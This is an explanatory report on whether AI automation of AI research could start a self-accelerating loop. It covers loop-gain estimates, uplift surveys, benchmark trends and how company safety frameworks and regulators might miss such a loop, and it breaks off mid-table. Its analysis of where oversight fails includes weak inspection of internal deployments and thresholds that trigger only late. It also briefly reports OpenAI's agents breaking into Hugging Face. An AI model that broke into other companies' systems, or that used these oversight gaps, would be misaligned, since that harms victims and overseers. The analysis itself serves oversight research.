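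The ECI is the better of the two for detecting a general acceleration, because a steep rise on one test barely moves an average of many, but an average can also hide a new ability for some time. ARC-AGI-3 is more useful for noticing that AI has learned to cope with unfamiliar situations, which would matter a great deal if Byrnes is right about what LLMs lack. A leap on such a test would be a good reason to investigate. The company behind the model could run its older models on the new harness and report whether the gain came from a new method, more compute or training aimed at the test. Halting research should require more evidence, since neither measure shows how much AI is contributing to its own improvement.

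### Why small experiments can miss a large improvement

The transformer shows how a new architecture can look at first. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared 103 transformers with 127 other language models. They estimated that the new architecture accounted for about a fifth of all algorithmic gains over nine years, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. That is a large gain for one idea, but not an explosive one. They added that the estimate could be too low if transformers also made it easier to turn extra compute into better models.

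In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older kind of network, grows with scale. They trained both at a range of small sizes and compared the compute each needed to reach the same performance. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much as the transformer at a low level of performance and 29 times as much at a higher one. Extrapolating these results gives a factor of about 77 for the largest models of 2017 and, even with an early version of the transformer, 352 at the scale of 2023.

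Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes, the switch to transformers and a later correction to how developers divide compute between larger models and more data, made up 88% of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other improvements they tested gave the same small benefit at every size.

An architecture that would be hundreds of times better at large scale might look like an ordinary improvement in a small test. It could even do worse than the old one at small sizes and overtake it only at larger ones. A laboratory might reject it, and outsiders who read the published results would have no reason to worry. The first clear sign could come only from a very large training run. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing a new method at several sizes, because an advantage that grows with size is a much stronger warning than a large advantage at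 a single size.

The same result makes a jump in a basement less likely, at least with ideas like the transformer, since someone with little compute would get only a fraction of the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two formulas for AI capability, C, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

In the first, better methods always help. In the second, offered as an extreme case, methods help only until A reaches T. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more compute. Automated researchers could then greatly improve methods without any existing machine being able to use the improvement.

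Cunningham and colleagues also suggest why this might not hold for a self-improving AI. Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they kept making their runs larger. An AI with a fixed amount of compute would have good reason to search for methods that suit small runs, and people have searched for those much less.

The factor of 352 is also uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), tiny by current standards, and a small error in the slope of the curves would grow over such a long extrapolation. Researchers have also put far less effort into scaling LSTMs than into scaling transformers. The general finding, that some methods help mainly at large scale, is more reliable than any of the larger factors.

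It also makes the loop gain harder to estimate, because the estimate depends on how fast methods are improving. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that uses the same modern transformer design every year and only adds compute. Its methods seem to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. But they stay exactly twice as efficient as plain transformers, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero. Someone using an outdated baseline could therefore report rapid progress at a company whose methods had not changed in years.

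### Growth spurts

An acceleration can also be real and then stop, as in the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect when AI improves only part of model training. They describe such a spurt with a simple formula:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is overall efficiency, A₁ is the efficiency of the part that AI cannot improve, and A₂ is the efficiency of the part that it can. The formula adds together the compute that each part uses. Suppose A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, and AI then increases A₂ tenfold three times.

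| A₁ | A₂ | Overall efficiency, A | Gain from the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 20 | 1.82 | 82% |
| 2 | 200 | 1.98 | 9% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2.00 | 0.9% |

Under the formula, a 1% rise in A₂ raises A by A₁/(A₁ + A₂) per cent. This is half a per cent at the start, but only about a hundredth of a per cent after two steps. The feedback from AI's work shrinks in the same proportion, even though AI is as good at its part as ever.

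A spurt can also end because one part has little room left to improve. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, its efficiency can at most double.

An experiment that Cunningham and other METR researchers published in July 2026 shows signs of this pattern. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first but gained almost nothing more after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labour kept producing improvements. This is only weak evidence, because the agents' results come from a single run on one task.

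Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as in making a finished model less expensive to run. They expect it to help less with architectures, which are expensive to test. Architecture may therefore be part of A₁, the bottleneck. If so, the formula implies that a new architecture could take the loop straight from well below the threshold to above it, though they do not discuss this. Suppose AI has raised A₂ to 200 and progress has stalled. If a person then finds an architecture that raises A₁ from 2 to 200, overall efficiency jumps from 1.98 to 100, because AI's earlier improvements are no longer held back by the bottleneck. A 1% gain in AI's part again raises overall efficiency by half a per cent.

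The most plausible way for a new architecture to cross the threshold without much warning is probably for a person to discover it at a company where AI has already improved everything else. This wouldn't require a discovery in someone's basement or a machine that redesigns itself. The earlier improvements would have to carry over, though, and code that AI had tuned for transformers might be useless for a different design. A company could prepare by tracking each part of training separately, because if it watched only the total, it would see a stall and might relax.

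### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even a lasting acceleration might be hard to see from outside, since a cascade needs only the narrow capabilities that help AI to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues contrast these with broad capabilities, which raise economic output. If ordinary work depended on data that companies could not easily collect, each gain in efficiency might add less to AI's broad capabilities than the one before. AI could then improve at AI research faster and faster while doctors, lawyers and builders noticed nothing unusual.

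Christiano's test would fail in that case, because the economy would not double any faster. He expected weaker versions of a powerful AI to transform the world before the powerful one arrived, which assumes they would be useful for more than AI research. The acceleration could be harmful even without faster economic growth. Software and mathematics are also easy to check, so AI could become very dangerous in computer security, for instance, long before it could do other work such as running a restaurant.

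A narrow acceleration could also turn into a broad one. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI that, while only trying to raise its benchmark scores, discovers an algorithm that learns from very few examples or keeps learning while people use it. Such an algorithm would be much like the new approach Byrnes expects, except that LLMs would have found it. Byrnes doubts that LLMs will find it without a lot of human help, but he says he is not sure this matters, because his main concern is what happens after the discovery.

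## How close is AI research to the threshold now?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a rough estimate of how strong the self-improvement loop has become. It implies a loop gain, G, of about 0.56, and a cascade needs a G above 1. However, they had almost no data on one of the three numbers that make up G, and other plausible inputs give values of G from about 0.1 to 1.2.

### The estimate of September 2026

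The return to research is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort, both measured in logarithms. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort each triple every year. They base the figure for effort on leading companies' staff, which has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's AI computing capacity, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The return is therefore ln 3/ln 3 = 1, which means that 1% more effort eventually makes AI methods 1% more efficient.

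Cunningham and colleagues estimate the effect of efficiency on capability from Epoch AI's data, in which models trained with ten times as much compute score about 15 points higher on the ECI. They assume that a tenfold gain in efficiency would raise the score just as much. On their scale the effect is 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points.

That leaves the effect of capability on research effort. They have almost no evidence for it, so they calculate how large it would have to be to reach the threshold. With a return of 1, the loop sustains its own acceleration if a 1% gain in efficiency leads to more than 1% more research effort. That gain adds only 0.065 points of capability, so a whole point would have to increase research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8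 had made its research 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured the effect of that switch, so Cunningham and colleagues look at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. About a year later, Anthropic's staff said that they produced roughly four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. If output grew fourfold at a steady rate over the 16 points, each point added about 9% to output, which is 0.56 times the gain per point that a cascade needs.

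By the same formula, G would have averaged 1 over those 16 points only if staff had reported an uplift of about 12x. (With continuous compounding, 16 steps of 15.4% multiply effort by 11.7.) The reported 4x is well below that, but the calculation pairs the uplift from Mythos Preview with the ECI score of Opus 4.8, a different model. If Mythos Preview scores higher, its uplift was spread over more points, so G was lower.

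### Inputs that change the answer

Cunningham and colleagues use the 2024 estimate that efficiency in initial training triples every year. The lower estimate for all stages of development, 3.5x a year, raises G only to 0.64. The higher one, 10x a year, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, makes the return to research ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1. Each ECI point then needs to add only about 7% to research effort to reach the threshold, so the 9% that seemed safely low gives a G of 1.18, which is above it.

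The other inputs give a reason to doubt this result. If a tenfold efficiency gain adds 15 points to the ECI, efficiency growth of 10x a year should by itself account for the ECI's recent rise of about 15 points a year. Training compute has also grown four- to fivefold a year, which should add another nine or ten points, for a total of about 25. Efficiency growth of 3x a year would bring the total to about 17, which is much closer to the actual rise.

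So 10x and 6.5 probably cannot both be right. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, each gain must add less to the ECI than the calibration assumes. Reducing the effect from 6.5 to about 3.9 makes the total match the actual rise of 15 points and lowers G to 0.71. This check does not prove that the loop is below the threshold, since training compute may have grown more slowly in recent years, but it makes the tenfold estimate less alarming.

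Averaging over 16 points can also hide a recent acceleration. Suppose AI doubled the staff's output over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The overall uplift would still be 4x, and the average would still be 9% per point. But each of the last four points would have added 17%, so G would be 1.13 and the company would already have crossed the threshold.

This case is hypothetical, and uplift has probably not risen evenly. Cunningham and colleagues think that each gain in capability now adds more to research than it used to, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A small improvement left an early language model still useless for research, but a similar improvement may now let an agent finish a project that it previously couldn't. If the 4x is correct, the average probably understates the present G.

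The calibration also leaves out some of the feedback. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues add a loop in which AI makes finished models cheaper to run, so a company can run more of them on research. This loop could take the total feedback past the threshold even if the main loop fell short. They think it is weak at present, because the agents in METR's NanoGPT experiment ran out of improvements quickly. The calibration omits the slower loop through revenue and new chips as well.

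### How much more do researchers get done?

The 4x figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway. Anthropic expects the real uplift was somewhat lower, and Cunningham and colleagues think 4x is very likely an overestimate.

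People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI on some of their tasks but not on others. They took about a fifth longer with AI, though they believed it had made them about a fifth faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is weak evidence about uplift in 2026, but it shows that survey answers can be wrong even about the direction of the effect. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, well below Anthropic's figure.

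"Uplift" also has several meanings, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) distinguishes. One is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This number can be huge, because AI makes it easy to do things that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. For example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software in April 2026, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on them, so the fixes were worth much less than four years of an engineer's time.

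Redwood Research prefers to define uplift as how much faster everyone at a company would have to work, with no AI at all, for the company to be equally productive. A company with 4x uplift would do equally well without AI if its staff did everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. The Redwood author guessed, with low confidence, that Anthropic's uplift was 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, and thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would also put it nearer 1.5x than 4x. A third possible meaning of uplift is how many extra employees the AI is worth. That is a weaker claim, since four people usually achieve less than one person working four times as fast.

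Even a real 4x for the staff would not give four times as much research, because experiments would still need compute. Redwood Research suggests this formula:

research effort = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If labour rises fourfold and compute stays the same, research effort rises to about 2.15 times its earlier level. About a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Overall progress would therefore be about 1.75 times as fast, close to the sustained doubling that Anthropic uses as a warning level. Redwood Research is unsure of the exponents behind this estimate and considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

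The table shows how each of these inputs would affect G. The first row uses the inputs that Cunningham and colleagues chose, and the other rows apply their formula to different inputs.

| Inputs | Extra research effort per ECI point | G |
|---|---|---|
| 4x uplift over 16 points, efficiency growing 3x a year | 9% | 0.56 |
| The same, with efficiency growing 3.5x a year | 9% | 0.64 |
| The same, with efficiency growing 10x a year | 9% | 1.18 |
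| 10x a year, with a smaller effect on the ECI to match its actual rise | 9% | 0.71 |
| Efficiency growing 3x a year, uplift rising from 2x to 4x over the last four points | 17% | 1.13 |
| 4x uplift for staff, with no extra compute for experiments | 5% | 0.31 |
| 1.55x uplift for staff, with no extra compute for experiments | 1.5% | 0.10 |

The low values in the last two rows are more believable than the high ones. Anthropic and both groups of outside researchers think 4x is too high, and hardly anyone doubts that experiments need compute. But these rows also spread the uplift evenly over 16 points, so they could miss a recent rise.

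An uplift figure describes how much AI helps now, whereas G depends on how much more the next improvement in AI will help. If uplift stayed at 4x while models kept improving, G would be zero. A company would have to repeat the same careful survey with each new model to learn how quickly uplift was rising. Redwood Research suggests that an outside party conduct such surveys and question people who understand the different meanings of uplift.

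### A check based on spending

Companies could estimate the effect of capability on research effort without a survey, because it depends partly on the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if companies spend sensibly, the effect equals this share multiplied by γ (gamma), which measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older data suggest that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, so a model that scores one point higher is worth about as much as having 15–30% more compute for running AI.

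Cunningham and colleagues do not calculate G this way, because no AI company has published the share. But their formula shows how large it would have to be. With a return to research of 1, G is

G = γ × share × 6.5

If a tenth of the budget is spent on running AI, G is between 0.1 and 0.2. Even with γ at 0.3, a cascade would require spending more than 51% of the budget on running AI. With γ at 0.15, the whole budget would not be enough. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the required share falls to between 24% and 49%.

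This is mildly reassuring, since salaries and experiments probably still take most of the money. But the estimate of γ combines two studies of different tasks and older models, and companies may not yet have worked out how much AI to use. If a company spends too little on a very useful tool, its current spending would understate how close it could quickly get to the threshold. The share may also be rising fast, as OpenAI's figures for internal coding suggest.

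### What would happen after full automation

G describes a company where people still do much of the research. The returns to research effort, r, apply once AI does all the research, and r could be above 1 even if G is well below 1 today.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for three fields of AI by comparing growth in the number of published papers with growth in algorithmic efficiency. The central values range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21). The intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) both include values below 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed near the central values and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

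The data behind these estimates are poor. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress for each field, so they assumed that the rate was constant. A count of papers on language also misses ideas from other fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, shortcuts between the layers of a network, which owe much to work on computer vision. The average estimate of λ, the benefit of extra labour, is 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers sped up improvements 2.6 times. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, but hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone.

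Estimates of r may be too high because companies were rapidly adding compute during the years they cover. Some methods, including the transformer, give much larger gains at large scale, so part of the measured software progress depended on having more hardware. A software cascade would have to run on roughly fixed hardware, where new methods might achieve less. Chan and colleagues therefore expect that r would be lower in a cascade than the historical data suggest.

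Other errors make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after initial training, such as teaching a model to use tools. They also treat a more capable AI as a larger number of ordinary researchers, although perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at the companies, so including it would lower the estimated growth in effort and raise the estimate of r. Nobody knows whether these errors outweigh the effect of compute.

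Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort directly, using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Its research staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute about 3.7-fold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight because that was roughly its share of research spending. With efficiency tripling each year, these figures imply an r of about 0.96. This is almost the same as the return of 1 in the September calibration, as expected, since both count compute as part of research effort.

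If compute stays fixed after automation and labour can only partly replace it, r has to be multiplied by labour's share of research effort. With a share of one third, Ho and Whitfill's central values fall to between 0.4 and 0.63, so a software cascade would not occur. Only the top of the interval for language models, at 1.07, stays above 1. Whether experiments need compute in this way therefore matters more than the exact value of r, and Whitfill and Wu reached opposite answers to that question in their two estimates.

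The equation may not hold at such speeds. Economists developed it for an economy whose research grows by a few per cent a year, but a company that automated its research might multiply its workforce a thousandfold. The equation puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so with enough of them it predicts almost unlimited progress in minutes, even though they would still have to wait for each other's experiments.

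### AI's share of the work

Figures from inside the companies are newer, but they mostly measure how much work AI does rather than how much it speeds up research. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company's typical engineer was also adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

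If writing code took 30% of an engineer's time and AI reduced that to nothing, the engineer would get only 1.4 times as much done. One guess, in a post from Redwood Research, is that even when AI writes 90% of the code, engineers are less than twice as productive, because much of the extra code has very little value. The share of code that AI writes is also nearly useless as an alarm from now on, because it cannot go above 100% and so has little room left to rise, however much AI improves.

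Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers more kinds of work. It rates tasks on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads", AI completes most of the task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that Claude led under 1% of AI research and development at the company in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

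In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the result the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The change is certainly fast, but a task at AL4 might be one that staff could have done in an hour, or one that they would never have started. If the 26% were a share of the staff's former working time and Claude now saved all of it, they would get about 1.35 times as much done, not counting Claude's help with the rest of their work.

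Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate them. A model might overrate its own part in a project. Newer models might also rate the same record differently, so the index could rise with no change in the work. People could check for these errors by rating a sample themselves, and by having the same model rate the records from both February and August.

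The index is most useful as evidence about timing. The poll behind the 4x figure took place in March, near the start of the rise. If AI's help grew a lot between March and August while capability rose by only a few points, the recent effect per point could be well above the 9% average. The index doesn't measure output, so it can't show whether that happened, but it does make the hypothetical case of a late jump in uplift more worrying.

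Choosing what to work on is still harder for AI than doing the work. Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. To test judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models what to do next. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. This does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly. The rise between models is more informative, because every model was tested on the same moments.

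### Time horizons and research tasks

METR's time horizons, which measure AI progress by how long the tasks a model can complete would take a person, have grown quickly. According to Anthropic, Claude models could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes in March 2024, 1.5 hours a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. The horizon used to double about every seven months. Anthropic says it now doubles every four months, while Chan and colleagues say it has doubled about every three months since 2024. They extrapolate that AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

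A cascade would make the doubling time keep getting shorter, whereas a constant doubling time, however short, is steady exponential growth. The doubling time did shorten around 2024, but coding agents arrived only in early 2025, so it is very unlikely that AI caused the change by doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the ECI became 90% faster in April 2024, and growth in time horizons 40% faster that October. It notes that companies were then developing reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its attempts. An alarm that responded to any acceleration would have gone off in 2024 for the wrong reason.

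Time horizons have also become much less useful as they have started to matter more. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, but METR's current tasks are too short to measure longer horizons reliably. In June 2026 it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and warned that they were not robust. If the doubling time for horizons had fallen to two months since the spring, METR's test might not have shown it. Even a reliable horizon would measure only success at well-defined software tasks, which are only part of research.

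AI's results look less impressive on tests based on real research. Chan and colleagues point out that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. These tasks are closer to the work that matters for the loop than a test of programming speed is. But scores for whole problems can hide progress on individual steps, and AI could speed up research considerably by doing the easier work around these problems while people solve the problems themselves.

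### The steady rise of the ECI

If AI were already greatly speeding up AI research, general capability should be rising faster. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. The ECI therefore rose only slightly faster over the whole period in which Anthropic's index went from under 1% to 26%.

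For a few months in the spring, AI progress seemed to be accelerating. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) describes how adding Mythos Preview affected the trend in Anthropic's own version of the ECI. If the trend changes at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it changes at Opus 4.6, which came out only two months before Mythos Preview, growth more than quadruples, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year.

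A line that starts just before a big jump will always be steep, so the second figure mostly reflects the choice of starting point. Mythos Preview may also have been a larger kind of model than its predecessors, in which case much of the gain came from extra compute, and later models would return to a slower pace. Anthropic may also have trained more heavily for its internal tests, according to the post. The best public models were back near the old trend by September, which supports these less dramatic explanations.

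A steady ECI trend is good evidence that the loop has not been strong for long. With a constant G of 0.56 and steady growth in other inputs, algorithmic efficiency would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as it would without AI. But the pace takes time to respond. If G had risen from zero to 0.56 six months ago, and λ and β were both 1, the growth equations imply that efficiency would now be improving only about 30% faster than before. Since larger training runs provide more than half of the rise in the ECI under this calibration, the index would be climbing by only about two extra points a year. Half a year of scores would not be enough to distinguish that from normal variation.

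The ECI could also miss an acceleration because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Slower growth in training runs could hide it too, and outsiders lack the compute figures needed to detect that slowdown.

### The figures that only companies have

Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would replace the guesses in their calibration. The most important are:

- the compute used to train each model since 2024, which would settle how fast efficiency is growing;
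- research spending on staff, experiments and running AI, with the growth of each;
- the share of technical advances that come from AI;
- how well AI performs on real problems in training large models, compared with people and with mixed teams at the same cost;
- the effect of a more capable model on research output, ideally from a randomised trial.

Several of these are ordinary accounting figures. The split of spending would be especially useful because it would turn the spending check from a hypothetical calculation into an estimate and improve the figure for the return to research. A company worried that rivals could learn from such numbers could give them to an auditor without publishing them.

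The trial would take more work, but it could measure the missing number directly. A company could let a random half of its teams use a new model first and compare how much research each half completed. If the new and old models were only one ECI point apart, a 9% gain would be hard to distinguish from a 15% gain. If they were four points apart, teams with the newer model would complete about 41% more research at the rate in the September calibration, and about 85% more at the threshold.

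## Who is watching for the crossing, and could they miss it?

The companies that hold the missing figures also judge whether their own models have become dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a voluntary document that lists dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company plans to take once a model has them. All three frameworks cover automated AI research, but none uses anything like a loop gain. Their thresholds are based on things a company can observe more easily, and some could be crossed long before a cascade or well after one had begun.

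### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold for automated research. Anthropic would consider it crossed if either its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress accelerated dramatically and automated research was the probable cause.

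Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), revised on 17 April, treats the same two ideas as separate levels. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026. It has two levels, High and Critical, and a model can reach Critical, the upper level, in two ways.

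| Threshold | What would count as crossing it | Leading or lagging |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | AI could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers | Leading for an explosion, perhaps late for a cascade |
| Anthropic, acceleration | AI capabilities improve twice as fast, plausibly because of automated research | Lagging, unless Anthropic acts on a forecast |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Leading |
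| OpenAI, Critical (ability) | An AI research scientist of superhuman ability | Leading for an explosion, perhaps late for a cascade |
| OpenAI, Critical (speed) | A new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months | Lagging |
| Google, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Lagging |
| Google, automation | AI can do all the work of any team that improves AI capabilities | Leading for an explosion, perhaps late for a cascade |

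Before a company relies on a model to replace its researchers, it could learn from tests that the model can do so, which would give some warning of an intelligence explosion. But a cascade can begin while people still do part of the research. OpenAI's High level requires only that a model give researchers a lot of help, so models would probably reach that level first.

The speed tests detect an acceleration only after it has happened, and they differ on how large it must be. If progress became three times as fast, it would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Google gives no number. The "historical rates" it compares against will include more and more AI-assisted progress, so the same speed will look less unusual over time. Anthropic avoids this problem by comparing against progress made without significant help from AI, and OpenAI avoids it by using a fixed 2024 baseline.

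Google can also use evidence of how much AI has sped up its own research, which is sensible because tests alone may be a poor guide to real work. It also sets "alert thresholds", meant to show when a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. But Google itself interprets all this evidence, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the revision, criticises the limited external accountability.

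According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, outside groups tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators. OpenAI has also not defined what counts as a superhuman research scientist or which safeguards the Critical level requires, according to the same critique.

A dispute about computer security shows how hard it is to hold a company to its own threshold. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI still rated its newest model High rather than Critical for cyber risk. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (2026). In August, OpenAI announced that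 it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. Outsiders could at least argue about the break-in because it had a victim, which faster research inside a company would not have.

### Anthropic's test of doubled progress

Anthropic's speed test has three conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect. The rate of improvement must also be twice the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Finally, automated research, rather than more staff or compute, must plausibly explain much of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely.

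Doubling progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) clarified the distinction in April because the earlier wording could have meant either. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9x. Doubling progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 81x. If compute still grows threefold, efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three normal years of software progress. If compute stops growing, efficiency has to grow 81-fold, which is four years of software progress. A chip shortage could therefore keep the alarm from going off even as software progress sped up.

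In the growth equations, with steady outside inputs, software progress settles at three times its unaided pace when the loop gain, G, is two thirds. If G rose slowly, the test would therefore trigger the alarm before G reached 1, the threshold for a cascade.

A fast rise in G is more dangerous because the pace of software progress takes time to respond. Suppose that λ and β are both 1, outside inputs triple research effort every year, and G jumps overnight from 0 to 1.1. The company is now in a cascade, but its pace of software progress takes about ten months to triple. If G had been at 0.56 for long enough for the pace to settle, the pace would reach three times its unaided level within two or three months of the jump to 1.1.

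Someone then has to measure the doubling. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the normal pace is about 15.5 points a year, so a doubled pace would add about 8 points in three months instead of about 4. One unusually good model can make that much difference, as Claude Mythos Preview did in spring 2026, but by September the best public models were back near the old trend.

Anthropic could have avoided a false alarm in the spring by waiting for more models. But if it measured the new rate over three generations, as it does for the baseline, it would need six months even if a new generation arrived every two months. An observer can confirm that an acceleration is sustained only after it has lasted for some time, and a real cascade would continue during that time.

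The words "or expect" let Anthropic act earlier on a forecast, but forecasts require judgement. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an older and lower threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. The new one has no such lower level for AI research, although Anthropic says that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. (A separate threshold, for AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, covers some of the same risks.)

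### What the companies would do

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic dropped that unconditional pledge in the version of 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's reason is that a company that paused alone would let developers with weaker protections set the pace, and would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. It now distinguishes what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of its commitments apply only when it can be confident that relevant competitors are doing the same. Outsiders can no longer count on Anthropic to pause, though it remains free to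 do so.

For automated research, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems. It also plans ambitious security projects, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and a published risk report reviewed by at least one outside expert. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, must approve the company's choice of reviewers. These measures could reveal sabotage or a dangerous model, but they wouldn't slow the self-improvement loop.

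Google would strengthen the model's security and review the risk before any external release or high-risk internal use. Further development does not require that review, so Google could keep building a successor as long as security was adequate. If a model posed a serious, unaddressed risk to the public, Google would "aim to" inform governments.

OpenAI makes the strongest promise. At the Critical level, it requires adequate safeguards during development, even for models it doesn't plan to release, and says it will halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. This is the only level with an explicit promise to stop, and under the speed test, the level would apply only after several months of progress at five times the 2024 rate.

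### Why outsiders may see nothing

A company can use its best research system for months before selling it, or never sell it at all. Users and independent researchers notice what a public model can do, but they have no access to an internal one. Kwon and Casper write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that internal systems often have fewer safeguards and more power. An internal system may be able to change the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

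Internal systems also have no natural moment for an inspection. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January and then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. No single change is large, but by March the system may be far more capable than the one the company assessed.

Three sets of rules partly cover internal use of AI: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The code of practice sets out how companies that sign it can comply with the AI Act. The table follows Kwon and Casper's January 2026 analysis.

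| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
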